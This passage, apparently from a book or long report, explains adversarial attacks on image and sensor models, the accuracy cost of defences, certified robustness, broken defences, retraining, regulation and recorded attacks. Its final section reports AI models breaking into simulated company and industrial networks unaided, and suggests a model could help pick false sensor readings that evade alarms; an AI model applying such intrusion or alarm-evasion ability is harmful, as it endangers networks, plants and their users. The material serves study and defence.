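The simple stop-sign model described earlier shows how defending against attacks can reduce ordinary accuracy. Its weights have size 0.01, and the attacker can change each pixel by 0.02. Suppose one pixel is on average 0.01 brighter in pictures of stop signs than in other pictures. The pixel raises a stop sign's score by an average of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but the attacker can use it to lower the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The model therefore does better under attack if it ignores this pixel, but ignoring thousands of such pixels makes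 it less accurate when there is no attack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests each model with a standard set of four attacks. The table shows average results for the defended models and, in the last column, the best accuracy of any ordinary model on unaltered pictures. ImageNet contains pictures in 1,000 classes.

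| Pictures | Limit on the attacker's change | Defended models | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 brightness steps per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total size of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 steps per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 steps per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

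The strongest defended model in the first row correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones. Even on unaltered pictures, it makes about 13 times as many errors as the best ordinary model (6.4% against 0.5%).

Part of this gap comes from the models' design rather than the defence. When Bunzel compared each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the gap averaged between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points across the four tests. The defended models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

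Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up for protection against attacks. In experiments reported in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), training with a larger safety margin raised accuracy under attack but lowered it on unaltered pictures. A small margin barely lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures but gave much weaker protection.

None of these benchmarks uses driving or medical data, but the penalty can be high with such data too, as it was for the 12-channel heart recordings. Adversarial training can also make a model reveal more about its training data.

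### A guaranteed radius

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for limits on the total size of the change.

In randomised smoothing, a program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each and runs the model on all of them. The most common answer wins. If an attacker changes the original slightly, the new set of noisy copies largely overlaps with the old one, so the vote can shift only a little. When the winning answer has a share p of the votes, the guaranteed radius is

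R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the typical size of the noise on each pixel. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, with a share p of the area below it. For p = 0.95, it is about 1.645, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × 1.645 ≈ 0.41.

The proof covers every possible attack within a radius of 0.41, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In a picture with 10,000 pixels, an attacker who changes every pixel equally can change each one by at most 0.41 ÷ √10,000 = 0.0041, or about one of the 255 brightness steps.

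More noise can extend the radius, but it also hides details the model relies on, so fewer answers can be guaranteed at larger radii. In a comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), one method guaranteed correct answers for 69.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 0.5, but only 29.2% at a radius of 3.0. These radii measure the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

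Researchers measure the size of an attacker's changes in different ways, so similar numbers can describe very different protection. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) reports a model guaranteed to classify 79.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at a radius of 8/255. That radius limits the total change to a picture, whereas the RobustBench limit allows each value to change by up to 8 brightness steps. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 values, so an attacker who spreads the total change evenly can alter each by only about a seventh of a step.

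The guarantee from randomised smoothing also has a small chance of being wrong, because the program estimates p from a limited number of noisy copies. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), this chance is usually below 0.1%, but each guarantee needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model. If one run took a millisecond, 10,000 runs in sequence would take ten seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres. Finding only the majority answer, without a guarantee, takes fewer runs.

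Lipschitz networks avoid the repeated runs because their design limits how fast the scores can change with the input. If the winning label leads by 1.5 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 3 points for each unit of change in the input, no change smaller than 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 can alter the answer. This guarantee has no random error, but the limit also restricts what the network can learn.

### Stickers, sunlight and heat exceed the bound

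These guarantees don't cover even a small black sticker on a white part of a sign. Suppose the sticker covers 1% of the picture, changing 100 of the 10,000 pixels from 1 to 0. The size of the change is √100 = 10, about 24 times the guaranteed radius of 0.41, even though a person can still read the sign.

Light can affect even more of the picture. Gupta and Passerone describe a test in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a model classified the sign as 80 km/h. Other researchers have studied shadows. In the earlier thermal camera example, a heat lamp darkened a pedestrian from brightness 212 to 25, a change of 187 steps, while the RobustBench limits are eight steps or fewer.

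Forged lidar pulses add, move or remove points, so the attacked scan may have a different number of points from the original. A limit on pixel changes therefore does not describe this kind of attack.

A larger radius would not always be better. A small tumour may change a medical scan less than a sticker changes a photograph of a sign, yet only the tumour should change a model's answer. No single distance separates changes that a model should ignore from changes that matter, so a radius cannot supply the missing specification.

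Researchers can guarantee protection against some physical attacks by describing those attacks directly. In 2022, Prateek Mittal's group at Princeton presented PatchCleanser, which masks different parts of a picture in turn and compares the model's answers. The masks are chosen so that at least one hides the attacker's whole patch. For a square patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, PatchCleanser guaranteed the correct answer for 62.1% of pictures, and its accuracy on pictures without a patch was 83.9%. The guarantee does not cover larger patches, reflected sunlight or a heat lamp.

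### Defences that failed against informed attackers

Most proposed defences have no proof that they work, so their reputation depends on how well their designers tested them. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before the model processes it. A change from 0.52 to 0.53 then has no effect, and a program that searches for small pixel changes that cause errors finds none, even though the model is as fragile as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out while computing which changes to make, then test the result with the rounding in place.

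In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked mainly by obstructing the attacker's search for inputs that fool the model, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against attackers who know how the defence works, called adaptive attackers, but these tests were often too weak. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences whose designers had tried to run such tests. In 2025, another team that included Carlini defeated 12 defences for language models, succeeding in more than 90% of attempts against most of them. The 2025 result is relevant to robots that use language models to interpret signs.

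Attacks have also got past defences for sensors. The frustum attack evaded checks that compare camera and lidar data, and sending pulses at a higher rate got past lidar fingerprinting. Zhang and colleagues describe a projector attack that flashes its pattern in short bursts to avoid anomaly detectors.

A good encryption method remains secure even if everyone knows how it works, because its security depends on a secret key that the owner can replace. A model that has been defended against attacks usually has no such key. Its weaknesses come from its weights, which may be the same in every car of the same type. The manufacturer also has to choose a defence before the attacker chooses an attack.

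### Patching code and retraining a model

The Heartbleed fix added a check that compared a message's stated length with its actual length. Engineers could read the changed lines, understand why they worked and test the functions that used them. The update removed the flaw from every server that installed it.

Retraining a model to resist an attack can change every weight, including those that affect answers unrelated to the attack. Suppose a car's model correctly labels 9,500 of 10,000 test pictures, and a retrained version labels 9,600 correctly. The new version may have corrected 300 errors and made 200 new ones. If many of the new errors involve people in wheelchairs, the car may be more dangerous despite the higher score. The manufacturer therefore has to test the whole range of situations again, not only the one it wanted to fix.

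Retraining on pictures of one sticker may leave the general weakness in place, because an attacker can search for another that works. When the fault lies in the training data, as with a backdoor, the manufacturer has to find the false examples first.

Updates to ordinary software can also cause harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Engineers traced the problem to one file and withdrew it within hours, although many machines needed repair by hand. A manufacturer can likewise return to an older model, but this brings back the weakness the new model was meant to fix. It is often quicker to add a rule that restricts or checks the model's output, such as a dose limit or a comparison with a map.

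### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020, governs the cybersecurity of vehicles in the European Union, Japan and other countries, but not the United States. In the EU, it has covered all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, test their protections and monitor vehicles on the road for attacks. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor.

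The list does not name adversarial examples or poisoned training data, and the regulation sets no minimum accuracy for a model under attack. Much therefore depends on how seriously the manufacturer and the approval authority treat these risks. A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates and requires manufacturers to check whether an update affects approved functions. This requirement would cover a retrained model that controls braking.

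Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-capable medical devices to plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities, to provide updates and to list their software components. The FDA's non-binding cybersecurity guidance explains how to meet these duties. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, also non-binding, names data poisoning, evasion and the extraction of information from models among the threats to consider.

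FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes to a model, including how it will retrain and test each new version. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer does not need a new authorisation for each update it covers. An urgent response to an unexpected attack might still fall outside the plan.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. However, Article 15 does not yet apply to high-risk systems, and it will never apply directly to some of the products discussed here.

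The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and changed which products they cover. The table shows the rules for these systems as of December 2026.

| System | Does Article 15 apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in water or electricity supply | Yes | From 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | Yes, but the Commission may limit it where device law protects people equally well | From 2 August 2028 |
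| Factory machinery | Not directly; the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft, including drones | Not directly; future rules for these products must take the Act's requirements into account | No fixed date |

The plant alarms described earlier may also fall outside Article 15, because the Act's introduction excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from its definition of safety components. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally remain exempt until their design changes significantly.

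Nobody has yet settled how much robustness is "appropriate". Technical standards are supposed to define this, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

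### The record of real attacks

The comparison so far has mostly used ordinary software at its best, and most programs fall well short of that. Few have a complete specification, and fewer have a proof that they meet it. The public list of known software flaws grew by more than 40,000 in 2024. By the end of that year, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded more than 1,200 flaws that attackers had used.

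Official warnings about sensors and learned models have mostly followed research rather than crimes. In 2017, a US government team that handles industrial security warned that sound could disturb motion sensors from several manufacturers. In 2020, the CERT Coordination Center published a notice about adversarial examples, which covered a class of learned models rather than one product. There was no specific practical fix, so the notice recommended adversarial training and ordinary layers of security.

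Criminals have attacked some learned models. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes two people in China who got past a tax system's face recognition by replacing a phone camera's picture with prepared video, a form of false data injection. They used the access to commit fraud worth about $77 million. The catalogue also describes a man in the United States who made false unemployment claims using stolen identities and forged driving licences. The licences carried photographs of him in wigs, so the face-matching model could correctly match him to them.

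Attackers also deceive sensors on a large scale without targeting a learned model. In August 2024, false satellite-navigation signals affected as many as 1,500 flights a day, according to the aviation group OPSGROUP. Much of this interference came from military activity.

Few attacks on learned models are on record, partly because they are technically difficult. Zhang and colleagues point out that weather, lighting and sensor noise make physical attacks less precise, and that black-box versions are usually weaker. Some published attacks assume knowledge that an outsider would be unlikely to have. In one, the attacker uses the victim's own lidar data to adjust false satellite signals.

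The records also miss some attacks. A software flaw normally gets an entry in a public list, but a pattern that fools one company's model usually does not. As with poisoning, investigators may also mistake the model's wrong answers for ordinary errors. The small number of known cases is therefore good evidence that such attacks are not yet a common criminal business, but weaker evidence that few occur.

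For most hospitals and factories, passwords, updates and backups still deserve attention first. This is because attackers have usually had simpler ways to get what they want than attacking a learned model, not because learned models are easier to secure. Some of those simpler ways also give attackers access to the sensor data.

### AI is making network intrusion cheaper

Some attacks on medical scans, glucose readings and plant alarms begin with a conventional break-in. The difficulty of breaking in has helped protect the learned models, but AI is now making break-ins easier.

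The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had reported only in April that a model had completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

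Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But many real networks, including hospital networks with outdated computers, are less well protected than this one.

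The institute has also tested models on a simulated industrial control network. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to break in, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

An intruder who reaches a plant's controls still has to produce readings that do not set off its alarms, and neither test covered this step. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote physical equations that detected attacks on a simulated water network, so a model with that ability could presumably help an attacker choose false readings that satisfy such equations.

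Defenders can use the same models to find and patch flaws in their networks before an attacker finds them. This will help least against attacks that use stickers, heat lamps or forged laser echoes, because those attacks never pass through the network.
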